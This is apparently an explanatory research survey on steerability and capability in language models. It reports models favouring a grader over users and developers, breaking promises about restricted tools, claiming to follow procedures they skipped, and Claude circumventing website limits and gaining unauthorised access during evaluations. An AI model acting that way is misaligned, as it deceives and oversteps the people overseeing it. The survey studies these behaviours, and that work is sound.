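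### When the grader becomes the goal

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The reward often comes from a grader, an automatic process that scores the model's work. During training, what the user wants and what the grader rewards usually coincide, much like reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tests what models do when the two conflict. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

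Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be a poor test, because the model might not believe it or might recognise that it was being tested. The researchers instead trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one way of writing a Python list and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code:

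grader gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, users want f)

R is the share of programs with feature f, so a positive gap means the model followed the grader's preference over the users'. The documents had to describe a conflict between the two because, if they had described only the grader's preference, a model might have followed it after inferring that users wanted the same thing.

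The researchers applied this to checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints tended to side more with the grader against users, and also against OpenAI's leadership. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. The documents said that the grader rewarded either completing tasks or being honest, and that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

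| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early checkpoint did. Its behaviour depended much more on the grader, even when that meant going against its developers. A test that measured only whether its behaviour could be changed would have rated it more steerable than the early checkpoint, but part of what changed was whose preferences it followed.

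*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account on OpenAI's blog, gives a simpler example. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it isn't evidence of how common such behaviour is.

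The researchers tested the method on models whose leanings they knew. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whether a model had been trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 points, although a similar model based on Kimi K2.5 changed far less. Reward-seeking is still distinct from reward hacking, because a model can learn a trick that fools a constraint checker without representing the checker.

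The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from coding tasks, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training a released model would have. The invented documents may also have drawn more attention to one party than another in ways the researchers didn't anticipate. Within those limits, the results are direct evidence that training for capability can weaken the control developers and users have relative to the grader.

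### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Varied training helped in CoinRun because it separated the coin from the end of the level. It can't separate reward from the grader, because the grader determines the reward in every environment. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward therefore scores well in all of them, and Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training may not distinguish it from a model that does what its developers intend.

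*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is rare at the start.

Training a model in more varied environments favours general strategies over habits that are useful in only one environment. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of training, spread evenly over 10 environments. A habit that is useful in only one of them gets 100 rounds of reinforcement, while a strategy of working out what the grader will reward could get up to 1,000. With 100 environments, the habit gets 10 rounds and the general strategy could still get up to 1,000. The same applies to working out what the user wants, as long as the grader rewards it just as often. The quality of the grading therefore affects which of these general strategies the model learns.

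Testing such arguments requires measuring what happens during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an equation from evolutionary biology to study how traits spread in a real model, tracking internal features as the model trained on school mathematics problems. Whether a feature correlated with reward at the start was associated with whether it became more or less common, but the size of the change varied between features.

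These results make the proposed mechanism plausible, but reinforcement learning doesn't always produce the effect seen in o3. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The study was one person's course project on a different model with different training, so it doesn't contradict the o3 results. The code, training documents and outputs are public, so other researchers can check whether the difference comes from the model or the method.

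## Agents at work: process rules, restrictions and reported incidents

People who hand work to an AI agent often care how it does the job as well as what it delivers. An auditor may tell it to read each file, and a programmer may tell it not to touch a certain folder. They usually can't tell from the final output whether the agent obeyed.

Suppose two agents search 50 files for errors and return the same correct list. One opened every file, while the other ran a script that looked for familiar patterns. Both agents get full marks for the list, but the script could miss an unfamiliar error in the next set of files. Grading only the result can also miss a violation of the folder rule. If an agent fixes a program by editing a forbidden file, the program still passes its tests. Comparing the folder before and after would reveal the edit, but if the agent only read a forbidden file, the evidence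 may exist only in the log of its actions.

### From agents' prompts to agents' actions

*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark in this area, used real agents' instructions but didn't follow the agents as they worked. It drew on system prompts from 50 agents, including the coding assistant Cursor. A system prompt is the standing text a model receives before any user message. Combined with user requests, these prompts made 707 instructions, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each.

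Of 15 models, o1-mini satisfied the largest share of individual constraints (59.8%), and QwQ-32B most often satisfied all constraints at once (27.2%). GPT-4o satisfied 58.5% of constraints, compared with 87.0% on IFEval. No model satisfied more than 42% of conditional constraints, such as including a keyword only if the output exceeds 100 words.

All 15 models scored between 39.8% and 45.7% on rules about tools, such as which functions a model may call, and the small Llama 3.1 8B did as well as GPT-4o. Scores on constraints stated in plain text varied more widely, from 45.6% to 59.8%. Following tool rules may depend little on general ability, but the similar scores could also mean that some of the checks were faulty.

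Qi and colleagues scored only each model's final response, which can show whether the model formatted a tool call correctly but not whether it followed a rule over 50 steps of work.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, used the tool-call log, an automatic record of every tool an agent uses. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files. They could open the files one at a time or hand them all to a batch tool. Shin measured the share of files that each model opened individually, and compared what the models promised with what they did:

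compliance gap = share of sessions in which the model agrees to the procedure − share in which the log shows that it followed the procedure

The table gives the share of files opened individually, with ten sessions per cell:

| Model | Default wording | Explicit ban on batch reading | "As a senior auditor" | "Deadline tomorrow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 31% | 100% |
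| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 93% | 60% | 70% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 62% | 48% |

With the default wording, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions and followed it in none. Shin presents the zeros as the main finding, but the default wording given in the paper, "check these files", doesn't rule out a batch tool. When the prompt banned batch reading, four of the six models opened at least 90% of the files individually. For those four, the result looks more like sensitivity to how the task is specified than a general failure to follow rules about method. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B are better examples of that failure, because they mostly ignored an explicit ban.

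The deadline's effect is harder to explain. It should have made the batch tool more attractive, yet it raised average compliance to 75%, above the 66% for the explicit ban. The wordings may have differed in ways their short labels don't show. The sessions also all used the same files, so 60 failures are weaker evidence than failures on 60 different tasks. However, a smaller experiment with medical, legal and educational material got the same result in all 45 default sessions.

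Two further experiments indicate that the models could often follow the procedure. Removing the batch tool raised compliance from 0% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, but only to 24% for Llama. After a single correction partway through the work, models followed the procedure in all 30 sessions where Shin tried this with the default wording.

Compliance also varied with the kind of procedure. Models recorded a reason for each decision 97% of the time when asked, but masked personal data before analysing it only 4% of the time. The masking task had no batch tool, so a shortcut of that kind can't explain the failures. Shin's explanation is that training rewards the text people see, which includes recorded reasons but not the order in which an agent masks and analyses data. The results fit this explanation, but Shin didn't test it by training models with different rewards.

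When models had to report their findings on each file before moving to the next, average compliance rose to 63%. This suggests that having models record their work as they follow a procedure is a practical remedy.

Shin also offers two theorems, the first about a model whose training reward depends only on its text. Two models that write the same words but act differently get the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine how they act. Shin concludes that a compliance gap is inevitable, but this also assumes that models will favour shortcuts when the reward permits them. The argument doesn't apply to training that rewards actions.

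According to the second theorem, nobody can detect the gap from text alone. However, the theorem shows only that text can't reveal the part of an agent's behaviour that is independent of the text, which is true almost by definition. Text may still contain clues. AI judges that saw only the text classified 40% to 53% of 29 sessions correctly on average, compared with about 33% by chance. Nine people did worse, and by majority vote they identified none of the 15 sessions in which the agent had followed instructions. Automatic scoring of the logs was at least 95% accurate, so logs are worth keeping whether or not the theorem holds.

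### Instructions about the reasoning

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and users may want to control that reasoning too, for example to limit its cost or to read it in their own language. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 300 mathematics and science questions, each with one rule, such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas. The rule applied either to the reasoning itself or, in a second condition, to a version of the reasoning that the model wrote out again as part of its answer.

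Models followed the rule 15.6% of the time in their reasoning and 57.3% of the time in their answers. Qwen3-235B had the highest rate in its answers, 78.7%, but followed the rule only 25.0% of the time in its reasoning. No model reasoned in capitals or in JSON when asked. GPT-OSS-120B used JSON in 75% of the answers that required it, so it didn't fail to reason in JSON because it couldn't write it. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because developers train models heavily on whether the final answer is right and pay little attention to the form of the reasoning.

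Models also followed fewer instructions in their reasoning on harder problems. Across the five sources of questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy and its compliance averaged 0.78. The correlation was positive for all six models, and remained so after Kwon and colleagues accounted for longer reasoning on hard questions. However, each correlation rests on only five points, so it would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

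The problem also affects answers. Qwen3-235B's compliance was 69.8 points higher in its answers than in its reasoning on school mathematics, but only 26.2 points higher on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Compliance in reasoning was already low, so the gap could shrink that much only if compliance in answers also fell steeply.

Telling the models that they had broken the rule and letting them try again raised compliance by 16.6 points, but no model reached 45%. Training on 238 examples raised compliance in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning from 11% to 27% but lowered its accuracy from 77% to 73%. Adding 715 examples raised compliance to 44% and lowered accuracy to 68%. Kwon and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to overfitting to the training examples, so better data might avoid the trade-off.

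These models date from 2025, and Kwon and colleagues left out the leading closed models because their developers didn't make the full reasoning available.

### Who may steer

Rules about how to work often come from someone other than the user. A commercial model typically takes instructions from the company that trained it, the operator that builds a product with it, and the person using the product. When these instructions conflict, the model can't follow all of them, so anyone measuring steerability has to specify whose instructions count.

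OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how its models should behave. It includes a "chain of command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, operators (which OpenAI calls developers) direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A bank can therefore limit its assistant to questions about banking, and a customer can't lift that limit by asking for a poem.

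*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that only the Spec itself can set rules at the highest, "root" level. The Spec also contains defaults. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, while context alone can override guidelines.

Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, measured what models do when a system prompt conflicts with a user's request. In one example, the system prompt requires at least eight highlighted sections, and the user asks for a meal plan with no special formatting. The correct response is to provide the meal plan with the highlighting.

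The table shows scores on IHEval, a benchmark of such cases. The first two columns of figures are for models that reasoned before answering. For the third, the researchers added a short hint that the system prompt takes precedence. For the last, they also trained the models on about 7,000 examples, half of which contained a conflict.

| Model | Instructions agree | Instructions conflict | Conflict, with hint | Conflict, after training |
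|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.5% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.3% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93.6% | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 49.2% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |

Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B are about three points apart when the instructions agree and 30 points apart when they conflict. Most of the 30-point gap would not show up in an ordinary instruction-following test. Qwen3.6 is newer and larger, so its advantage could come from size, training or both.

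The hint raised Qwen3.6's score by 20 points. The model could already prioritize the system prompt in most cases, but it didn't always do so without the hint. The same hint added only two points for Qwen3-4B, which needed training.

That training provides some of the more direct evidence that this part of steerability can change while general capability stays about the same. It raised Qwen3-8B's conflict score to 17 points above its score with the hint alone, while the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 80.9% to 80.6%.

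Higher scores here are good for operators but not always for users. Whenever a model resolves a conflict correctly by this standard, the user does not get what they asked for. In a study like the one by Vafa and colleagues, those cases would count towards the steerability gap.

### When a refusal is the right result

If a model refuses a task because a rule with higher authority forbids it, the refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. It isn't an ordinary steering failure either, since the model followed the instructions of whoever had the authority to decide. Counting such refusals as failures would make a model look less steerable the more reliably it obeyed its operator.

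Not every refusal deserves this treatment. GPT-5.2's refusals in Vasileva's benchmark, for example, were steering failures, because the tasks were possible and harmless.

Running the same request with and without the rule helps to distinguish the cases:

| Without the rule | With the rule | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task | Declines | The rule caused the refusal |
| Does the task | Does the task | The model ignores the rule |
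| Declines | Declines | The model lacks the ability, or refuses for another reason |

Operators can remove their own rules for such a test, but rules that a developer has trained into a model are much harder to remove. When rules are trained in, researchers can compare how the model handles a forbidden request and a harmless one that needs the same skill, such as writing a phishing email and writing a genuine reminder from a bank.

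Zheng and colleagues' safety results show why models need to be tested on both harmful and benign requests. The researchers put rules against harmful content in the system prompt and tested the three Qwen3 models on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to get around such rules. Training on harmless formatting conflicts improved the models' handling of harmful requests by 18.6 to 27.6 points but slightly worsened their handling of benign ones. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they need more experiments to distinguish better obedience to the rules from a greater tendency to refuse.

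### Intent and restrictions in developers' rules

When a rule blocks the obvious way to finish a task, an agent can stop, ask for help or look for a way around the rule. Two developers have recently published guidance on this, and they emphasize different things.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that capable models have to do more than interpret specific instructions, because they will meet situations that the instructions don't address. The earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) already combined fixed rules with defaults that users and operators could change. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar in philosophy and practice.

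Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail rather than work around a rule, THE Journal reported that month. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

An agent that has to update a spreadsheet may find that it has no permission to edit the file. Under Microsoft's draft, it should leave the task unfinished rather than make an editable copy and redirect everyone to it. An emphasis on intent might seem to favour the copy, because it would give the user the update they clearly want.

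The new Model Spec doesn't go that far. Mowshowitz reports that under it, models should follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and should not get around a restriction through delegation or indirect action. A model should warn a user who seems to be making a mistake, but not substitute its own judgment for the user's. So OpenAI's agent should probably also leave the file alone and ask the user or suggest an alternative. The two documents differ more in how much interpretation they expect of a model than in whether it may evade a rule.

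Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. An agent often can't tell whether a restriction is a deliberate prohibition or an accidental setting that its owner would gladly change.

If a test awards points only for finished tasks, an agent that correctly stops at a restriction gets the same score as one that couldn't do the work, and an agent that evades the restriction and finishes the task scores higher than both.

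### Incidents outside the benchmarks

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Two of the report's four categories involve getting around a restriction instead of stopping, for example to reach data behind a fee. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

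The cases are valuable because nobody designed them as tests of obedience. Shin's agents worked with prepared files and a conveniently placed batch tool, whereas these restrictions were ordinary features of the web. The cases show that the behaviour occurs outside a benchmark, but not how often. Calculating a rate would require the number of times Claude met a similar restriction, including the times it stopped.

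Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious incidents, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security evaluations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

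Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million, which is misleading because most of the transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of security evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search found three of the four incidents, or one in 47,000. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000 because they count different sets of transcripts, and neither can be used to predict what would happen in ordinary office work.

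The rate of violations also depends on whether it is measured per completion (a single model output) or per task. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found models circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A long task can take hundreds of completions. If each of 200 completions had an independent 0.01% chance of containing a violation, about 2% of tasks would contain at least one. The true share would be lower if violations cluster in a few tasks, and higher if the monitoring misses some.

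The security incidents are also hard to classify as steering failures. According to Anthropic, the models kept attempting the exercises they had been given, except in some cases when they tried to end the task. They followed the specified goal closely but mishandled a limit that the instructions left out, because the people who wrote them believed there was no outside system to reach. Under the new Model Spec, which addresses a similar situation, OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a simulation.

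Researchers can also turn an incident into an experiment. Anthropic altered one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, despite acknowledging a greater possibility of harm. Confusion about the setting therefore does not fully explain that case. Repeating such a run many times, with and without an explicit restriction, would measure how often the model takes offensive actions in a realistic situation.

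### Whether capability creates more ways around a rule

A more capable agent may notice workarounds that a weaker one would miss. It may also understand restrictions better and find more legitimate ways to finish, so its rate of violations could move in either direction. These hypothetical agents face a task that they can't complete within the rules:

| | Weaker agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
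| Finds a workaround | 10% | 80% |
| Uses the workaround, once found | 50% | 10% |
| Breaks the rule overall | 5% | 8% |

The stronger agent is only a fifth as likely to use a workaround it finds, but it breaks the rule more often because it is more capable and finds more of them. An incident count would show the rise from 5% to 8% but not the improvement in steerability.

To separate capability from steerability, researchers could give several generations of agents the same tasks, with the usual route blocked and a known set of workarounds available. They would test each agent with instructions that permit the workarounds, to measure how often it can find and use one, and again with instructions that forbid them. If an agent uses a workaround in 80% of runs where they are permitted and 8% of runs where they are forbidden, the restriction reduces workaround use by 90%.

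Some tasks should have a legitimate solution that is hard to find. On those, a stronger agent might break fewer rules simply because it has less need to. Other tasks should have no legitimate solution, so that the only correct result is to stop and report the problem. Scoring would have to use logs of the agents' actions. The prompts should vary how the restriction is worded, since Shin's results changed so much with the framing.

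None of the studies here compared how well weaker and stronger agents follow rules when both have many ways to evade them. Shin found that two models followed the procedure completely after a shortcut was removed, but didn't test whether stronger models discover more shortcuts. Zheng and colleagues found that a newer, larger model handled conflicting instructions much better, but they tested written answers, where a model has few ways to evade a rule. The incidents Anthropic reported involve capable agents with many possible actions, but they don't include weaker agents in the same situations.

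## Whether steerability keeps pace with capability

Comparisons of a few models at a time give mixed evidence on whether steerability keeps pace with capability. Larger Llama models changed texts by closer to the right amount than smaller ones but caused nearly as many side effects. Larger Qwen3.5 models did modestly better on ComplexIF, and GPT-5.5 satisfied every constraint more than three times as often as GPT-5.2 in Constraint Saturation Evaluation. Statistical studies of many models can show whether steerability and capability usually rise together, although most were designed to answer other questions.

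### How factor analysis works

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers use factor analysis to estimate how many underlying variables, called factors, are needed to explain this pattern. They can't observe factors directly, so they infer them from the correlations between scores.

In the simplest version, a single general factor affects every benchmark. Each benchmark has a loading, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how closely its scores follow the factor. If two benchmarks share only this factor, their correlation equals the product of their loadings.

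If a knowledge test has a loading of 0.9 on the general factor and two instruction-following tests each have a loading of 0.6, the general factor predicts a correlation of 0.54 between the knowledge test and either of the others, and 0.36 between the two instruction-following tests. If those two correlate at 0.70 instead, they share something that the general factor doesn't cover, and a researcher would add another factor for it, which might be steerability. A correlation of only 0.36 would give no sign that they share anything beyond general ability.

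### More than 4,000 open models

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,287 submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models run by the company Hugging Face. They used the models' answers to individual questions on six benchmarks: IFEval, which uses program-checked constraints; MMLU-Pro, which covers general knowledge; and four tests of mathematics, science and reasoning.

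After comparing six possible structures, they chose a "bifactor" model, in which every answer depends on the general factor, g, and on a factor s that is specific to the benchmark. The probability that a model gets a question right is

P = σ(a·g + c·s − b)

Here b is the question's difficulty, a and c measure how strongly the question depends on each factor, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 50%.

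Hardy and colleagues then estimated how each factor changes with a model's size and tuning, allowing for differences between the contributors who submitted the models. The table gives the effects in the factors' own arbitrary units:

| Factor | Effect of ten times more parameters | Reliability | Effect of chat template or instruction tuning | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 | −0.22 | 0.86 |
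| Specific to IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 | 1.82 | 0.99 |
| Specific to MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Specific to MATH Level 5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Specific to GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.66 | 0.44 |
| Specific to MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 | −1.03 | 0.47 |
| Specific to BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.05 |

Reliability is β² / (β² + τ²), where β is the effect and τ is how much it varied across repeat analyses with different samples of questions. A low value can mean that the effect is badly measured or that it is close to zero. IFEval's value is low mostly because the effect is close to zero. The published figures imply a τ of about 0.10, so making a model ten times larger changed whatever is specific to IFEval by −0.08 ± 0.10, compared with 1.05 ± 0.19 for the general factor.

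Two other results suggest that there is something substantial for that factor to measure. IFEval's was the most reliable of the six specific factors, at 0.68 on held-out data, against 0.25 to 0.62 for the rest. Tuning also changed which benchmarks a model did well on more than it changed overall scores. The type of tuning accounted for 1.9% of the variation in scores, while its interaction with the benchmark accounted for 4.9%.

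This fits the InstructGPT result, in which training models to follow people's requests helped more than making them larger. It also extends that result from one family of models to thousands of submissions.

### What the IFEval factor can and can't show

The analysis is consistent with larger models following instructions better. The general and specific factors are uncorrelated by construction, so any part of instruction following that improves along with everything else counts towards the general factor, g.

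If a model gets a question with a = c = 1 right half the time, the estimates imply that a model ten times larger would gain 1.05 through g and lose 0.08 through s, for a success rate of σ(0.97), or 73%. Using a template or instruction tuning instead would add 1.82 through s and subtract 0.22 through g, for a success rate of 83%. Both changes help, but the estimated gain from size comes from general ability. Hardy and colleagues likewise argue that raw scores can rise with size through g even when the specific skill doesn't improve.

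However, the construction doesn't force the specific effect to be zero, since the part specific to MMLU-Pro tended to rise with size, by 0.52. The near-zero figure for IFEval therefore suggests that following instructions requires something that size alone doesn't supply, though it doesn't show that steerability as a whole stays the same as models grow.

The tuning variable is ambiguous. Hardy and colleagues treat a chat template, the fixed layout that shows a model where the user's message begins and ends, as a sign of instruction tuning. But the template also describes the format in which the model received the test questions.

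The analysis puts chat models, which have had training such as learning from human preferences, in a separate category. This category's estimated effect on the IFEval factor is −0.84, almost the same as the −0.86 for models with no tuning. A chat model can also have a template, in which case the two effects add up to 0.98. Nearly all of a chat model's estimated advantage over an untuned model is therefore associated with the template.

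There are two plausible explanations. The template may identify instruction-tuned models more reliably than the "chat" label, since contributors supplied the labels and Hardy and colleagues warn that their quality is unknown. Or tuned models may follow instructions well only in the format they were trained on, in which case part of the 1.82 would reflect specification sensitivity. Running the same tuned models with and without their templates would distinguish the two explanations.

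IFEval was also the only instruction-following benchmark of the six, so the factor tied to it reflects everything peculiar to that test, including the benefit of training on its 25 types of constraint. Tülu 3 8B, which scored 82% on IFEval and 29% on IFBench, could score high on this factor without being especially steerable. Adding IFBench and AdvancedIF to the analysis would show whether scores on instruction-following tests still correlate after the general factor is removed, as in the example with loadings of 0.6.

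Hardy and colleagues also raise the possibility of a trade-off, because the template was associated with lower scores on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of loosely structured reasoning. The estimate is −1.03, but its reliability of 0.47 implies that it varied by about 1.1 between repetitions. The estimate is therefore too unstable to establish that instruction tuning lowers these scores.

The data are also a poor guide to the present because the submissions end in March 2025 and exclude the leading closed models. Many submissions are modified or merged versions of a few base models. Parameter count is only a rough substitute for capability, since a new model can outperform an older one several times its size. The study is observational, so contributors who used templates may have differed in other ways. Bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in data on people, but nobody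 has established whether they do the same for language models.

### Dimensions that the data leave out

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI applied a related method, principal component analysis, to the benchmark scores behind its capabilities index. The method finds weighted sums of the scores, called components, that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. The largest component accounts for about half the variation. Every benchmark listed for it has a positive weight, so a model that scores high on this component tends to do well on all of them.

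The next component is much smaller and borderline distinguishable from noise. It gives positive weights to tests of agents that use computers or run a simulated factory, and negative weights to tests of vision and difficult mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all versions of Claude, hence the title, and GPT-5 scores lowest.

This is some evidence that a developer's priorities can move models in a direction other than general ability. The post describes two possible explanations for the large component. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the benchmarks, so improving it raises every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and they rise together because developers work on all of them at once. The post treats the smaller component as slight evidence for the contingent world. If the contingent explanation is right, steerability would keep pace with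 capability only as long as developers kept working on it.

Neither component measures steerability, and probably no component of these data could. None of the benchmarks listed with the largest weights is a dedicated instruction-following test. The closest is LiveBench, which has an instruction-following category alongside others such as mathematics and coding, but a single overall score doesn't show the instruction-following result separately.

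Adding one steerability test wouldn't solve the problem. In a set of 39 benchmarks on a common scale, a benchmark completely unrelated to the others contributes 1/39 of the variation, or 2.6%. Random data would produce components at least that large, so the analysis would treat that benchmark as noise. Steerability would stand out only if several benchmarks measured it and their results were correlated.

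A September 2026 version of the index has four skill axes instead of one. They are named after the benchmarks that define them: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The four axes predict held-out scores far better than a single axis does, which is good evidence that one number misses real differences between models. But none of the axes is about following instructions.

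The four axes also depend on assumptions. Only 6% of possible model-benchmark pairs have a score, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of axes. One assumption is that each release in a model family probably improves on the previous one on every axis. The data can override this, but with so few scores per model, an analysis like this could easily miss a skill that had stopped improving.

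High correlations between benchmarks can also mislead when the models tested vary widely in ability. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (0.79 within a category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 across categories), but warns that these figures partly reflect the range of models. METR's time-horizon results, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

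The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests is its general ability plus a component specific to that test, and that the specific components are unrelated. The correlation between the tests is then

r = (variance of general ability) / (variance of general ability + variance of the specific component)

If general ability has a standard deviation of 3 and the specific components each have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the two tests is 9/10, or 0.9. Among recent models whose general ability has a standard deviation of only 1, it is 0.5. A user choosing between this year's leading models would therefore find one test a much worse guide to the other, even though the tests haven't changed.

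Steerability could likewise rise strongly with capability over six years and still be hard to predict from capability among models released in the same month.

### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

The most direct comparison of trends comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), for which researchers at Princeton University tested 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

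The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used the 26 airline tasks left after an earlier audit found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times. They also tested the models with paraphrased instructions, tools that failed at random, and changes to the format of tools and data.

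They used these runs to calculate 12 metrics in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their overall reliability score averages the first three groups. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 18 months covered, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The conference version of *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* covers 15 models and reaches the same conclusion.

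Reliability is broader than steerability, though, and most of the metrics concern other qualities:

| Metric | What it measures | Bearing on steerability | In newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy with paraphrased instructions, relative to the original | Direct: it measures specification sensitivity | Modest, uneven gains |
| Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule | Direct, for rules set by the operator | Clear improvement |
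| Outcome consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same result | Indirect | Little improvement |
| Robustness to faults and format changes | Accuracy when tools fail or data arrive in a new format | Mostly a matter of skill | Near the maximum for most models |
| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate | None | Clear improvement |
| Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher for successes than failures | None | Better on τ-bench, mostly worse on GAIA |

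The two metrics that bear directly on steerability point in different directions, so the headline result can't simply be carried over to it.

Prompt robustness is a model's accuracy on paraphrased prompts divided by its accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. A model that falls from 60% to 54% scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 20% to 18%. Because the measure is a ratio, a model doesn't score higher just because it is more accurate.

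It also hides gains and losses that cancel out, as most did in the study by Hua and colleagues. In the τ-bench figures, each of the 26 tasks is worth almost four percentage points, so noise could easily hide a small but real improvement.

The improvement in compliance is more encouraging. On τ-bench, a language model checked whether agents had made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped an identity check, or let a customer persuade them to break a policy. Each developer's newest models broke these rules least often.

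Some of that improvement probably comes from greater capability. Wrong amounts were the most common violation, and an agent can miscalculate a refund while trying to follow the rule. The other three rules are closer to tests of steerability, specifically of an operator's ability to set limits that customers can't remove. It would be useful to know how much of the improvement came from those three.

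### A consistency score that can fall as models improve

Outcome consistency contributed much to the overall conclusion, and the way it is calculated matters for any claim about lagging. To separate consistency from accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues divide the variance of each task's results by p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and subtract the ratio from 1.

When results can only be pass or fail, the variance is itself proportional to p(1 − p), so p cancels out. A task gets full marks if all five runs agree and one fixed low mark otherwise, whether the agent succeeded four times or once. The score therefore depends only on the share of tasks on which all five runs agree.

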